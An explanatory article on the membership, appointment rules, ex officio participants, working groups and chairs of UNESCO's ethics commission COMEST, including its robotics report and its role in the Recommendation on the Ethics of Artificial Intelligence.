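# Who Sits on UNESCO's COMEST: Appointments, Chairs and Members since 1998

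## What COMEST is and how its 18 members are appointed

The World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, or COMEST, is a purely advisory expert body of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The acronym comes from its French title, *Commission mondiale d'éthique des connaissances scientifiques et des technologies*. UNESCO's elected head, the Director-General, appoints its 18 members from around the world. The heads of several other scientific bodies also take part because of the posts they hold. After each session, the commission reports to the Director-General, who passes the results on to UNESCO's governing bodies. It began with subjects such as fresh water, energy and outer space, and later took up nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

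UNESCO was already addressing the ethics of science in 1974, when it issued a recommendation on the status of scientific researchers, an early attempt to set out how science should serve society. According to Adam Briggle's encyclopedia entry *World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology*, the General Conference, UNESCO's assembly of member states, formally recognised in the early 1990s that scientific and technological change raised questions that called for ethical reflection. The General Conference approved the creation of COMEST in 1997. UNESCO was partly motivated by a concern, which Leiv Sydnes (2021) describes in *COMEST*, that harmful effects of research, if ignored, could erode public trust in science as a whole. The Executive Board, the smaller group of states that oversees UNESCO between General Conferences, adopted the commission's founding rules on 7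 May 1998, so accounts of COMEST date its founding to either 1997 or 1998.

Those rules, UNESCO's *Statutes of the COMEST* (1998), make the commission responsible for advising UNESCO on its own programme in the ethics of science and technology. Article 2 then adds four tasks with a wider audience:

- to be a forum where people exchange ideas and experience
- to detect early signs of "risk situations"
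- to advise decision-makers on those risks
- to promote dialogue between scientists, decision-makers and the public

No single profession covers all of COMEST's tasks, and the rules on who may sit on it are correspondingly loose. A toxicologist, for example, might be good at detecting risks but poor at advising ministers.

### Article 3, step by step

Under Article 3 of the Statutes, the Director-General must consult the National Commissions and the academies of science in UNESCO's member states before appointing members. Each National Commission links its country's government and institutions with UNESCO, so governments can give their views through it. The Director-General need not follow the advice, publish it or give reasons for departing from it.

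The Director-General then chooses the members. The Executive Board did not give itself a vote on the names, or require an open call for candidates or a shortlist. For example, then-Director-General Irina Bokova appointed the Dutch philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek, who joined in 2016, according to the University of Twente's *Peter-Paul Verbeek in UNESCO Commission on Ethics*.

Article 3 requires candidates to be "eminent personalities" in science, professional engineering, law, philosophy, culture, religion or politics. A theologian or a former minister is therefore as eligible as a physicist, and some people qualify in more than one field. COMEST's *Members of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (2014) includes Philippe Busquin of Belgium, a nuclear physicist and former government minister. Candidates must also have the competence and authority that the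 commission's work requires, but the article sets no test of competence and does not require a record in the ethics of science.

The Director-General must also take "due account" of geographical distribution and cover a range of disciplines and schools of thought. There are no quotas by region, country or field, but the 18 members listed in UNESCO's *Composition of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (August 2024) came from 18 different countries. Seven of these were in Europe, all EU members, and four were in Africa. Neither the United States nor Canada had a member. Briggle sees COMEST's global reach as both a strength and a weakness, because general principles agreed by people from around the world can end up far from the local conditions where people have to apply them.

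Once appointed, members serve in a personal capacity, as individuals rather than representatives of a government or employer. They do not have to give up other posts, which would be impractical to require because the Statutes provide for travel and subsistence costs but mention no salary. Some members have held office in the kinds of institution that the Director-General consults. On the 2014 list of COMEST members, Rajaona Andriamananjara, an economist who chaired the commission at the time, was also president of Madagascar's academy of science, arts and letters, and Rainier Ibana sat on his own country's National Commission. Neither case broke a rule, but both somewhat blurred the distinction between the people consulted and the people appointed.

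A term lasts four years and the Director-General can renew it once, so members normally serve at most eight years. If a member resigns or dies, the Director-General appoints a replacement for the rest of that term only. The Statutes don't specify whether this partial term counts as one of the replacement's two permitted terms. They also contain no procedure for dismissing a member. The Director-General's influence over sitting members therefore comes mostly from the power to grant a second term, which no longer applies once that decision is made.

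Article 3 also calls for the replacement of half the members every two years. Since members' terms can be renewed, "replacement" must mean that half of the seats come up for decision. To start this cycle, the Director-General had to choose nine of the first 18 members for a short term ending on 31 December 2000.

These rules come from the 1998 text. Article 10 allows the Executive Board to amend it, on its own initiative or on a proposal from the Director-General, so the current rules could differ. Later evidence matches the original on the main points. When Sorbonne University announced the appointment of the computer scientist Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, a member since 2020, it described a commission of 18 scholars whom the Director-General appoints in their individual capacity. The 2024 list also has 18 names, each with a span of exactly four or eight years. This evidence reveals little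 about whether other clauses have been amended.

UNESCO shifted the cycle of terms by a year at some point between 2000 and 2013. Counting in two-year steps from the end of 2000 always gives an even year, but the terms on the 2014 list ended in 2013 or 2015, and those on the 2024 list end in 2025 or 2027. UNESCO could have made the change through a formal amendment or by lengthening or shortening one round of terms.

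### The rotation on the August 2024 list

The years of service on the 2024 list sort the 18 members into four groups.

| Years of service | Members | Position at the end of the term |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2025 | Mouïn Hamzé (Lebanon), Javier Juárez Mojica (Mexico), Amedeo Santosuosso (Italy), Sang Wook Yi (Republic of Korea) | Second term complete, must leave |
| 2022–2025 | Inés Camilloni (Argentina), Ying Chen (China), Sašo Dolenc (Slovenia), Julia Schubert (Germany) | First term complete, may stay |
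| 2020–2027 | Japhet Bakuwa (Malawi), Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni (Morocco), Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem (South Africa), Tereza Stockelova (Czech Republic) | Second term complete, must leave |
| 2024–2027 | Maria Patrão Neves (Portugal), Christian Gamborg (Denmark), Tetsuji Iseda (Japan), Matthias Kettemann (Austria), Chakanetsa Mavhunga (Zimbabwe), Adriana Ocampo (Colombia) | First term complete, may stay |

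Eight terms ended in 2025 and ten end in 2027, although the rule that half the terms end each time would give nine in each year. Most likely, a seat due to come up in 2025 fell vacant and the Director-General filled it with a new four-year term from 2024. An ordinary resignation would not explain the difference, because a replacement inherits the old end date, and nobody on the list has the two- or three-year term that would mark a mid-term replacement. A new four-year term would depart slightly from Article 3, but it would be practical, since few eminent people would accept the remainder of someone else's term.

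The table also shows that at least four seats had to change hands at the end of 2025, and that up to eight could. For the end of 2027, the range is four to ten. Eight of the 18 members were in their second term in August 2024, so renewal is common, but the renewal rate cannot be calculated from the list because it omits people who left after a single term.

### The appointments of 2026

The first new member known to have joined after the 2025 terms ended is Chidi Oguamanam, a law professor who works on intellectual property and Indigenous knowledge. The University of Ottawa announced his appointment on 24 August 2026. His four-year term suggests that he took one of the eight seats whose terms had ended, because a member filling a mid-term vacancy serves only the rest of that term. Hamzé, Juárez Mojica, Santosuosso and Yi had reached the eight-year limit, so a full commission needed at least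 three new members besides Oguamanam. It is unclear who they are and whether Camilloni, Chen, Dolenc and Schubert received second terms.

August looks late for a seat that fell vacant on 31 December. A change of Director-General may explain the delay. Khaled El-Enany took office on 15 November 2025, about six weeks before the eight terms ended (Smedley, 2025). Unless his predecessor had already settled the appointments, El-Enany had to consult National Commissions and academies across the member states in his first weeks in office.

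Earlier rounds suggest that the 2026 round was not unusually late, and no source connects its timing with the change of Director-General. Argentina's national research council, CONICET (2022), reported on 28 September 2022 that Camilloni had joined COMEST, although UNESCO dates that term from 2022. That news came even later in the year than in 2026, under an established Director-General. In 2016 the news came sooner, when the University of Twente announced Verbeek's appointment in May. Employers' announcements are an unreliable guide to timing, however, because a university may publish weeks or months after receiving UNESCO's letter, and UNESCO can count a term from January whenever it signs the letter.

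The Statutes would not settle the matter either, because they set no deadline for appointments and have no clause keeping departing members in office until their successors arrive. A Director-General who was slow to make appointments could leave COMEST with ten members for months, and the only explicit rule this would arguably break is the one that fixes the number at 18.

### The dispute over the US members

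Giving one official so much discretion raises the question of who influences that official. John Daly raised it in February 2009 in *A Concern Raised by Change in U.S. Members of COMEST*, an editorial on a blog about UNESCO and science. He noted that Robert P. George, a professor of jurisprudence at Princeton University, was now a member, and that Midge Decter, an author and editor, was a former one. He believed they were the only two people from the United States who had ever served, apart from ex officio members.

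Daly objected that neither George nor Decter seemed expert in the ethics of science and technology, though COMEST had just been discussing climate change, the status of researchers, nanotechnology and the ethics of information. He granted that George was a distinguished legal scholar with a strong interest in ethical questions. He also objected to their politics, describing both as very conservative, with ties to the administration of President George W. Bush. He added that UNESCO had appointed no US citizens before the United States rejoined the organisation, and then appointed these two. This made him suspect that UNESCO's staff might have shown "undue deference" to government representatives.

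This last step is opinion, and Daly presented it as such. He wrote that the facts made him "suspect" deference, and he discussed pressure from the US State Department only as a possibility. He offered no letter, witness or rejected candidate as evidence. According to a note at the foot of the editorial, the views were his alone and not necessarily those of the group Americans for UNESCO.

Part of the pattern also soon proved wrong. In a comment under the editorial, Daly reported that a reader, Sid Passman, had reminded him of another member, M. R. C. Greenwood, an American scientist with long experience in science policy. So there had been at least three US members, and one of them had the kind of background whose absence Daly regretted. The comment does not give the dates of Greenwood's service. If Greenwood served before the United States rejoined UNESCO, the claim about earlier appointments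 is also wrong. If Greenwood served afterwards, that claim still stands, but UNESCO's choices since the return look less one-sided.

The Statutes also require consultation with National Commissions, so a recommendation from somebody close to a government is not in itself irregular. Law, culture and politics are all eligible fields, which covers a professor of jurisprudence and arguably an editor and essayist. Article 3 calls for various schools of thought, and a conservative legal philosopher may well add one that a commission of university ethicists would lack. Daly himself wanted the commission to represent a range of philosophical positions, and he accepted that the US government could properly help UNESCO find qualified Americans, as long as it did so tactfully.

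The reply answers the second complaint better than the first. Article 3 requires both an eligible field and competence, and working in an eligible field does not prove competence. Daly's question about Decter was fair, since the editorial's profile of her lists only writing, editing and seats on the boards of conservative organisations. People outside UNESCO cannot easily answer it, because the Director-General need not disclose whom the National Commissions and academies proposed, or why one candidate was chosen over another. Critics who suspect pressure have only the final list as evidence, and UNESCO has no public record with which to refute them if they are wrong.

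### A different method: the UN's panel on AI

The United Nations has since used a more public process to fill a comparable body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, and the Secretary-General issued an open call for candidates in October, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. More than 2,600 people became candidates. China Daily reported that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's office for digital technologies and UNESCO reviewed them. UNESCO's own rules do not require this kind of competition for COMEST.

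The Secretary-General proposed 40 people for the UN's artificial intelligence panel in early February 2026, and on 12 February the General Assembly appointed all of them for three years. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records a vote of 117 to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Like the members of COMEST, the panel's members serve in a personal capacity.

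An open call and a recorded vote give outsiders much more to check, but they did not keep governments out of the process. The United States used the occasion to object to the panel's very existence, which its representative called an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about one expert, whom Russia had nominated and who, according to Ukraine's representative, managed a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine's complaint was about independence, much like Daly's, but Ukraine made it on the record at the moment of appointment, while Daly had to work backwards from a list of members. It had no more effect than Daly's, because the Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list. Ukraine could only abstain, and the expert joined the panel with the other 39.

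## Ex officio members, outside specialists and working groups

COMEST's meetings include people other than its 18 appointed members. Outside specialists contribute on particular subjects, and governments may send observers. Under Article 3.5 of UNESCO's Statutes, the presidents of eleven other bodies are also invited to take part in the commission's work.

| Body | Where it belongs | What it does |
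|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC) | UNESCO science programme | Coordinates ocean research and observation |
| Man and the Biosphere (MAB) | UNESCO science programme | Studies how people and ecosystems affect each other, and runs a network of biosphere reserves |
| Management of Social Transformations (MOST) | UNESCO science programme | Connects social science with policy |
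| International Geoscience Programme (IGCP) | UNESCO science programme | Supports joint projects in geology |
| Intergovernmental Hydrological Programme (IHP) | UNESCO science programme | Works on fresh water |
| International Bioethics Committee (IBC) | UNESCO ethics body | Independent experts who advise on bioethics |
| Intergovernmental Bioethics Committee (IGBC) | UNESCO ethics body | Government representatives who discuss bioethics |
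| International Council for Philosophy and Human Sciences (ICPHS) | Outside body | Federation of scholarly organisations in the humanities |
| International Social Science Council (ISSC) | Outside body until 2018 | Represented the social sciences |
| International Council for Science (ICSU) | Outside body until 2018 | Represented scientific unions and national academies |
| Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs | Outside body | Brings scientists and public figures together to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons and armed conflict |

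Seven of the eleven posts are inside UNESCO, so most of the invitations connect COMEST with work the organisation already runs. For example, when COMEST studied the ethics of fresh water, the president of the hydrological programme had a standing invitation to take part.

The list in the Statutes may not be complete in practice. UIA's *Commission mondiale d'éthique des connaissances scientifiques et des technologies de l'UNESCO (COMEST)*, an entry in a yearbook of international organisations, includes the European Space Agency among the invited bodies, but Article 3.5 does not mention it. COMEST had an early subcommission on space policy, which would explain the agency's inclusion, and other clauses allow COMEST to consult or admit further organisations.

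### Members or guests

Later sources usually call the eleven presidents "ex officio members", a term that does not appear in the Statutes. Article 3.5 only provides for inviting them "to participate in the work of the Commission".

Ex officio participants also differ from the 18 appointed members in practice. The international non-governmental organisations on the list, such as Pugwash, have to pay for their own representatives. Term limits do not apply to ex officio participants, because the invitation passes to whoever holds the post next. Only the 18 are bound by the rule about serving in a personal capacity. Pugwash has sent a deputy in its president's place for years at a time, whereas the Statutes do not provide for an appointed member to send one.

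It is unclear whether the ex officio participants can vote, because the Statutes have no general clause on voting. Under Article 6, "the Commission" elects its officers, and Article 3.1 defines the Commission as 18 people, so a literal reading would exclude the eleven presidents from these elections. However, COMEST writes its own Rules of Procedure, which the Director-General approves, and those rules could settle whether the presidents can vote.

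COMEST's membership list from about 2014 and UNESCO's from August 2024 include only appointed members, so they don't show who held the other seats or whether those people attended meetings.

### Why some sources count ten

Briggle's *World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology* (written about 2004) counts eleven ex officio members, which matches the Statutes. Sydnes's *Ethical Advice across Scientific and Geographic Borders* (2021) says UNESCO set up the commission with ten, which cannot be right for 1998 because Article 3.5 already listed eleven posts.

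Sydnes's figure of ten could well have been right for 2021. According to the International Science Council's *The ISSC-ICSU merger process*, ICSU and ISSC completed their merger in 2018 and launched the new council at a founding assembly in Paris that July. The merger combined two of the eleven presidencies, leaving ten. Sydnes notes in the same article that ICSU is now the ISC, but he does not connect this with his figure.

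The merger does not explain every count. Sorbonne University gave the number as eleven when it announced El Fallah Seghrouchni's appointment, although her term began in 2020. The university may have relied on an older description of COMEST. The 1998 Statutes name eleven posts, but unless UNESCO has since added one, at most ten people have been able to fill them since July 2018.

### The Pugwash seat and the robotics report

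An ex officio participant without a vote may still influence an advisory body by proposing a topic. Pugwash's seat is the clearest known example. British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics* records that John Finney deputised on COMEST for Ambassador Jayantha Dhanapala, the Pugwash president, from 2012 to 2017. It attributes the commission's study of the ethics of modern robotics to "an initiative from Pugwash".

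British Pugwash followed up a suggestion Finney made at COMEST's 2012 meeting by holding a two-day expert workshop on military robots at the University of Birmingham. British Pugwash's *Report of a Workshop* dates it to 20–22 March 2013, and its *The ethics of military robotics* (2013) names the funders as the Network for Social Change, the Marmot Trust and a research institute at the university. As far as the record shows, COMEST did not pay for this preparatory work.

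That May, COMEST met in Bratislava and heard a short report on the workshop. According to British Pugwash's *The ethics of developing technologies*, the commission accepted a recommendation to consider adding the issue to its future workplan. COMEST and Pugwash also held a joint session on the ethics of converging technologies, with two of the main participants from Birmingham. Finney attended COMEST's meeting in Quebec in October 2014, where the commission continued to discuss converging technologies and also worked on climate change and the status of researchers.

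COMEST adopted its robotics report in September 2017. According to British Pugwash, the recommendations included a complete ban on developing and using autonomous weapons. Pugwash (2015) had already reported that one of its own working groups condemned their development.

This account comes from British Pugwash, which has an obvious reason to claim credit for a UN body's report. The workshop report mentioned Finney's suggestion in 2013, so British Pugwash did not invent that link after seeing the outcome. But in Bratislava the commission agreed only to consider the topic, and British Pugwash gives little detail about the three years between the Quebec meeting and the finished report. Other participants may have pressed for the same subject.

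The finished report also went beyond Pugwash's main concern. SGR's *Robotic warfare* (2019) describes it as covering the ethics of robots in civilian settings as well as how new weapons fit with the laws of war. By 2017, many scientists and campaigners outside Pugwash also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. Pugwash probably helped put robotics on the agenda, but it is much less certain that it shaped the report's conclusions.

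This kind of influence does not require a seat. Sydnes writes that proposals for new topics come from commission members, other UNESCO bodies and international organisations. He regretted that the international chemists' union, IUPAC, of which he is a former president, had never suggested one. Still, Finney could make his suggestion in person and return the next year with a workshop report, which would be harder for an organisation writing from outside.

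### From working group to adopted report

COMEST has delegated much of its drafting to smaller groups from the start. Briggle lists four early subcommissions, on fresh water, space policy, energy and the information society, and working groups on subjects such as ethics education. Each group surveyed an issue and made recommendations to COMEST or other decision-makers. The freshwater subcommission also created a network to identify good practice in water use.

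The Statutes have no separate procedure for working groups. They give COMEST an "open-ended structure" and permit it to bring in specialists, and the rest follows from the general rules and from practice:

1. COMEST takes up a topic. The Director-General draws up the agenda of each session after consulting the chair, so a proposal needs some support at the top.
2. A group of participants forms and calls on outside specialists where it lacks knowledge. COMEST and the Director-General agree the conditions for consulting them. UNESCO pays their costs when the commission asks for a hearing.
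3. The group writes a draft. Members of the International Bioethics Committee may comment on it and contribute to it, and COMEST's members do the same for that committee's reports.
4. The full commission discusses the text and adopts it as a COMEST report.
5. The report goes through the Director-General to UNESCO's governing bodies.
6. Member states decide whether to act.

The exchange of drafts in the third step comes from UNESCO (2017), an internal evaluation that includes a response from the programme's managers. The evaluators found strong support for integrating the two committees more closely, possibly by merging them, and recommended combining their working groups on related topics. The managers replied that combined groups would cost too much, and offered to expand the committees' practice of commenting on each other's reports. The evaluators also found that UNESCO's ethics committees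 had no broad way of consulting people at the national level, which makes the choice of outside specialists more important.

Sources differ on the final step. Sydnes writes that COMEST's reports go to the General Conference for discussion and adoption. The Statutes require only that the Director-General transmit the results, and COMEST adopted the robotics report itself. The General Conference must adopt a text before UNESCO can issue it as a formal recommendation to governments, as happened with artificial intelligence.

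### The Extended Working Group on AI

COMEST studied artificial intelligence through an Extended Working Group that included specialists from outside the commission. The group's *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is dated 26 February 2019. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) credits the study to the group but does not identify the group's leader or distinguish COMEST's members from the outside specialists.

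The group concentrated on AI's implications for UNESCO's fields of culture, education, scientific knowledge, and communication and information. It separately considered peace, sustainability, gender equality and the particular challenges for Africa. It also pointed out that no global instrument covered all the fields that guide the development and use of AI, which gave member states a reason to write one.

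UNESCO produced two further documents in March and July 2019, on whether a standard-setting instrument was desirable and what form it might take. COMEST's study was then the technical basis for discussion at the General Conference in November. The member states instructed the Director-General to prepare a recommendation, a text that sets out principles and invites governments to apply them but needs no ratification. The matter had started in a COMEST working group, and governments made this decision about nine months after the date on the study. The robotics report, by comparison, came five years after Finney's suggestion.

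### The 24 experts who drafted the Recommendation

A separate Ad Hoc Expert Group, rather than COMEST, drafted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Director-General appointed its 24 members, from all of UNESCO's regions, in March 2020 solely for this task. Their term was 24 months, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*.

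The two bodies did share people. IAMCR's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, a media research association's copy of a UNESCO page, names the six officers whom the expert group elected:

- Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, chair
- Sang Wook Yi, rapporteur
- Constanza Gomez Mont, Irena Nesterova, Golestan (Sally) Radwan and Peter-Paul Verbeek, vice-chairs

At least three of the six officers were also on COMEST. Yi was already a member when the commission produced its study. Ruttkamp-Bloem joined after the study, and IAEA's *Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* (2020) gives her first term as 2020–2023. Verbeek was COMEST's chair at the time, according to the University of Twente. The Director-General chose the 24 experts, but the experts chose the officers, which suggests that COMEST's members were well regarded by the other experts. It is unclear how many of the other 18 experts were also on COMEST.

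UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) cites COMEST's study as the source for its treatment of education, science, culture and communication. The draft also lists COMEST among the bodies UNESCO should work with to promote the finished text.

The drafting was much more open than that of an ordinary COMEST report. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the experts worked online, in working groups that six of them coordinated, and completed a first version in May 2020. UNESCO then held consultations from June to August. More than 800 people or organisations responded online, about 1,000 participants joined regional meetings and workshops, and the consultations produced over 50,000 comments. More than 100 observers registered for the week in which the experts revised the text, and the group finished its draft on 7 September.

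Governments then sent written comments before negotiating the text in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records around 300 participants, representing 102 member states as well as observers. The United States, then not a UNESCO member, attended as an observer. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 24 November 2021, nearly three years after the date on COMEST's study.

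## The chairs of COMEST and how they are chosen

COMEST elects its own chair, but UNESCO's Director-General convenes and staffs the commission and largely sets its schedule. UNESCO's Statutes call the chair the President, while many later sources use "Chairperson".

Under Article 6, the commission elects a chair, two vice-chairs and a rapporteur at each ordinary session. These four officers form the Bureau and serve until the next ordinary session. The only exception to election was the first chair, whom the Director-General appointed. The article includes no procedure for nominations or voting and does not reserve the post of chair for any region or field. It also sets no limit on re-election, so a chair could serve until reaching the eight-year limit on membership.

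The length of a chair's mandate depends on when ordinary sessions are held. They should take place every two years, but the first five, in Oslo (April 1999), Berlin (December 2001), Rio de Janeiro (December 2003), Bangkok (March 2005) and Dakar (December 2006), were 15 to 32 months apart. An officer elected in Rio would have served less than half as long as one elected in Oslo.

### What the chair can do

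The chair can ask for an extraordinary session. The Director-General must consult the chair before drawing up a session's agenda or calling a meeting of the Bureau. The Director-General must also consult the whole Bureau on the date and place of each session.

The decisions stay with the Director-General. For example, the Statutes allow but do not require the Director-General to agree to a request for an extraordinary session, which also depends on UNESCO having the money. The Director-General also provides the commission's staff, chooses a UNESCO official as its Executive Secretary and has a representative at Bureau meetings. A chair who fell out with the Director-General would have no independent office to continue the work from.

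COMEST's extraordinary sessions have become fairly routine. The Jamaica National Commission for UNESCO's *Joint session IBC, IGBC & COMEST, 19-20 September* (2022) announced the 12th, and UNESCO's *Session Program* (2024) lists the 13th, in September 2024. Both coincided with meetings of UNESCO's two bioethics committees, which suggests that the sessions follow a regular timetable more than they reflect a chair's response to emergencies.

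The Director-General's power to grant second terms can also affect whether a chair is able to finish the role. Peter-Paul Verbeek joined COMEST in 2016 for four years and became chair in 2019 for two years, according to the University of Twente, his employer at the time. His first term as a member would have ended within months of his election as chair, so he needed a second one to finish his time in the role.

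The same mismatch can leave gaps in the Bureau, and the Statutes have no rule for filling them. COMEST's membership list from about the start of 2014 names three vice-chairs and two rapporteurs, one more of each than Article 6 allows. The terms of one vice-chair, Rainier Ibana, and one rapporteur, Henry Richardson, had ended on 31 December 2013, so the list most likely includes both the departing officers and their replacements. The biologist Zabta Khan Shinwari says he was vice-chair in 2020–2021, although Verbeek's Bureau dates from 2019. COMEST therefore seems to replace officers between ordinary sessions when it has to.

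### The chairs since 1998

Sources identify six chairs, but leave at least two gaps.

| Chair | Country | Field | In office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigdís Finnbogadóttir | Iceland | Languages, theatre and politics | 1998–2001 |
| Jens Erik Fenstad | Norway | Mathematical logic | About 2001 to 2005 or 2006 |
| Unclear | | | From 2005 or 2006 to 2008 or later |
| Rajaona Andriamananjara | Madagascar | Economics | In office around the start of 2014; left by the end of 2015 |
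| Marie-Hélène Parizeau | Canada | Medical and environmental ethics | From 2015 or 2016 to 2019 (probable) |
| Peter-Paul Verbeek | Netherlands | Philosophy of technology | 2019–2021 |
| Unclear | | | From late 2021 to about 2023 |
| Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem | South Africa | Philosophy of science and AI ethics | From about 2023; end date unclear |

Four of the six known chairs came from Europe or Canada and two from Africa. None came from Asia, Latin America or the Arab states, though someone from one of these regions may have served during the gaps in the record. The last three known chairs were philosophers.

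### Vigdís Finnbogadóttir

Vigdís Finnbogadóttir taught languages and directed the Reykjavík Theatre Company before serving as president of Iceland from 1980 to 1996. She was the first woman to be democratically elected head of state.

The Director-General named her as chair in January 1998 and asked her to advise on the Statutes and propose members. The Executive Board did not adopt the Statutes until May, so the clause letting the Director-General appoint the first chair confirmed a choice already made. Being asked to propose members also gave her more influence over who sat on the commission than the Statutes give any later chair.

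Vigdís Finnbogadóttir had no scientific background, but Article 3 allows members from culture and politics, and as a former head of state she was well placed to get ministers to listen to a new advisory body. The InterAction Council, an association of former heads of state and government, says in its profile *Vigdís Finnbogadóttir* that she concentrated on the ethics of energy, fresh water and the information society. These were also the main subjects of the Oslo session in 1999.

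Sources disagree about how long she chaired COMEST. The InterAction Council gives 1997–2001, while *Permanent Delegation of Iceland to the OECD and UNESCO*, from the Embassy of Iceland in Paris, gives two years. The 1997 start date probably comes from the General Conference's decision that year to create COMEST. The 2001 end date is more convincing, because the commission held an ordinary session that December, where it would have elected a Bureau.

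The embassy's figure is harder to reconcile with the dates. The Oslo session took place fifteen months after her appointment, and the Berlin session another 32 months later. The embassy may have been thinking of the standard two-year mandate. Her term most likely ran from January 1998 to December 2001, nearly four years.

### Jens Erik Fenstad

Fenstad was a professor at the University of Oslo from 1968 to 2003. He had also led the international union's division for logic, methodology and philosophy of science, and he helped found the Abel Prize for mathematics. Academia Europaea's *Jens Erik Fenstad* confirms that he chaired COMEST but gives no dates. He probably took over in Berlin in December 2001, and he was still speaking for the commission when it met in Bangkok on 23 March 2005.

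His speech there, COMEST's *Opening Remarks at Fourth Session of the World Commission* (2005), was unusually frank for a ceremonial occasion. He told ministers and UNESCO officials that the rhetoric around COMEST had sometimes been "splendid", but that expectations had perhaps been too high for the resources available. This was after a large increase in funding. Briggle's *World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology* reports that the operating budget had risen by 50 percent, to $3.8 million for 2002–2003.

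Fenstad said that COMEST began with specific problems, such as managing fresh water, and moved to the broader subject of environmental ethics after the 2002 Johannesburg summit on sustainable development. The commission contributed a booklet of good practice in water use to a world water forum in Kyoto in March 2003. It also studied the precautionary principle, the idea that people should sometimes act against a serious threat before the science is certain.

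Fenstad gave particular weight to education. He thought ethics could not be "a top-down activity", because people had to share in forming the principles they would live by. COMEST had written a report on the teaching of ethics and held a youth forum alongside its meetings. He hoped both would create pressure from below to keep ethical questions in public debate.

Another early task was to study, with the International Council for Science, whether scientists should have a common code of conduct. According to Sydnes, the two bodies agreed that scientific organisations would write codes for their own disciplines and UNESCO would develop the ethical framework behind them. The chemists' union had a draft by 2008, but its leadership did not want a traditional code and never formally approved the final version. The episode shows that COMEST has little control over what happens to its advice, whoever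 chairs it.

### The gap before Rajaona Andriamananjara

Fenstad could have handed over the chair in Bangkok in 2005 or in Dakar in December 2006, since the commission held elections at both sessions. The next chair in the record, Rajaona Andriamananjara, probably did not succeed him directly. Andriamananjara's second four-year term as a member ended in 2015, so he probably joined COMEST only in 2008.

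Alain Pompidou, a French professor of medicine, may have been chair in the years between. He had been rapporteur of the subcommission on outer space and wrote its report, *The Ethics of Space Policy*. However, according to Wikipedia's article on him, he became vice-chair in 2004, and a vice-chair does not automatically succeed the chair.

It is also unclear whether Pilar Armanet chaired COMEST. She is a Chilean lawyer and politician who was her country's ambassador to France from June 2006 to December 2009. Living in Paris, where UNESCO has its headquarters, is not evidence that she held the post.

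*Ethics of Science in Africa* (2006), a notice on a blog about UNESCO and science, lists the topics for the commission's Dakar meeting as toxic waste, genetically modified organisms, the responsibilities of scientists and a draft bioethics curriculum.

Andriamananjara was chair by about the start of 2014. He also led Madagascar's academy and headed the country's newly founded committee on the ethics of science and technology, the kind of body that COMEST wanted more countries to have. He was probably still chair when COMEST met in Quebec that October, and he had to leave by the end of 2015.

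### Marie-Hélène Parizeau

Marie-Hélène Parizeau is a professor of philosophy at Université Laval in Québec City, where she has led a research group on medical and environmental ethics since 1987. UNESCO divides these two subjects between two bodies. The International Bioethics Committee deals with medicine and the life sciences, while COMEST deals with most other science and technology, including its effects on the environment.

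Her first term on COMEST ended in 2015, so she probably joined in 2012. She had become a vice-chair by about the start of 2014, most likely replacing Ibana. The commission could see her work as a deputy before it elected her chair.

The exact dates of her chairmanship are uncertain. Andriamananjara had to leave at the end of 2015 and Verbeek took over in 2019, so she could have chaired the commission for up to about four years. If she held the chair throughout, the commission must have re-elected her at least once.

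In those years the commission completed its robotics report and its study of AI. Two UNESCO texts it had contributed to appeared in 2017: a declaration on ethical principles in relation to climate change and a recommendation on science and scientific researchers. UNESCO's *World Philosophy Day 2022* (2022) credits COMEST with an important role in developing both.

It is unclear how much of this was Parizeau's doing. As an environmental ethicist, she would have been a useful chair while the climate declaration was being drafted. But in Quebec in 2014, when she was a vice-chair, the commission was already working on climate change and the status of researchers, and the idea of a robotics study dates from 2012. A COMEST report can take five years and a chair's mandate lasts about two, so most chairs inherit unfinished work and leave some to their successors.

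This also affects how much credit Verbeek should get for COMEST's interest in digital technology. Sydnes wrote in 2021 that the commission had worked extensively on digital technology for the previous three or four years, which would mean the work was under way by 2018 at the latest, before Verbeek became chair.

### Peter-Paul Verbeek and technological mediation

The University of Twente announced that Verbeek had been "appointed" chair in 2019, though under the Statutes the commission must have elected him. UNESCO (2021) still called him chair in a programme for a philosophy event that November.

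Verbeek argues that technologies help shape what people perceive and do, an idea known as technological mediation. Many people instead think of technology as a neutral tool that simply helps them act on aims and values they already have.

One of his main examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan shows the fetus on a screen, apart from the mother's body, and lets doctors measure it against medical norms. Parents and doctors can come to see it as a separate individual and a possible patient. The scan also changes the moral decisions parents face. Once scans are widely available, even turning one down is a choice, and if a scan reveals a serious condition, parents may have to choose whether to continue the pregnancy.

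Verbeek applies the same reasoning to ethics. When he joined COMEST in 2016, he told the University of Twente that technology raises new ethical questions and also "will influence our ethical framework as a whole". Cameras and smartphones, for instance, may change what people expect privacy to cover. An ethicist who judges a new device only by today's idea of privacy could miss that change, which is the most important effect.

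The idea is awkward for a commission that tries to write general principles. If technologies alter the standards by which people judge them, a society could come to accept a harmful technology by getting used to it. Verbeek can reply that explaining how values change does not mean approving of every change. People can still criticise the results, and can do so earlier if they look for these effects while engineers are designing the technology. Even so, his view gives COMEST a reason to revisit its principles as technologies spread, which is hard for a body that rarely meets.

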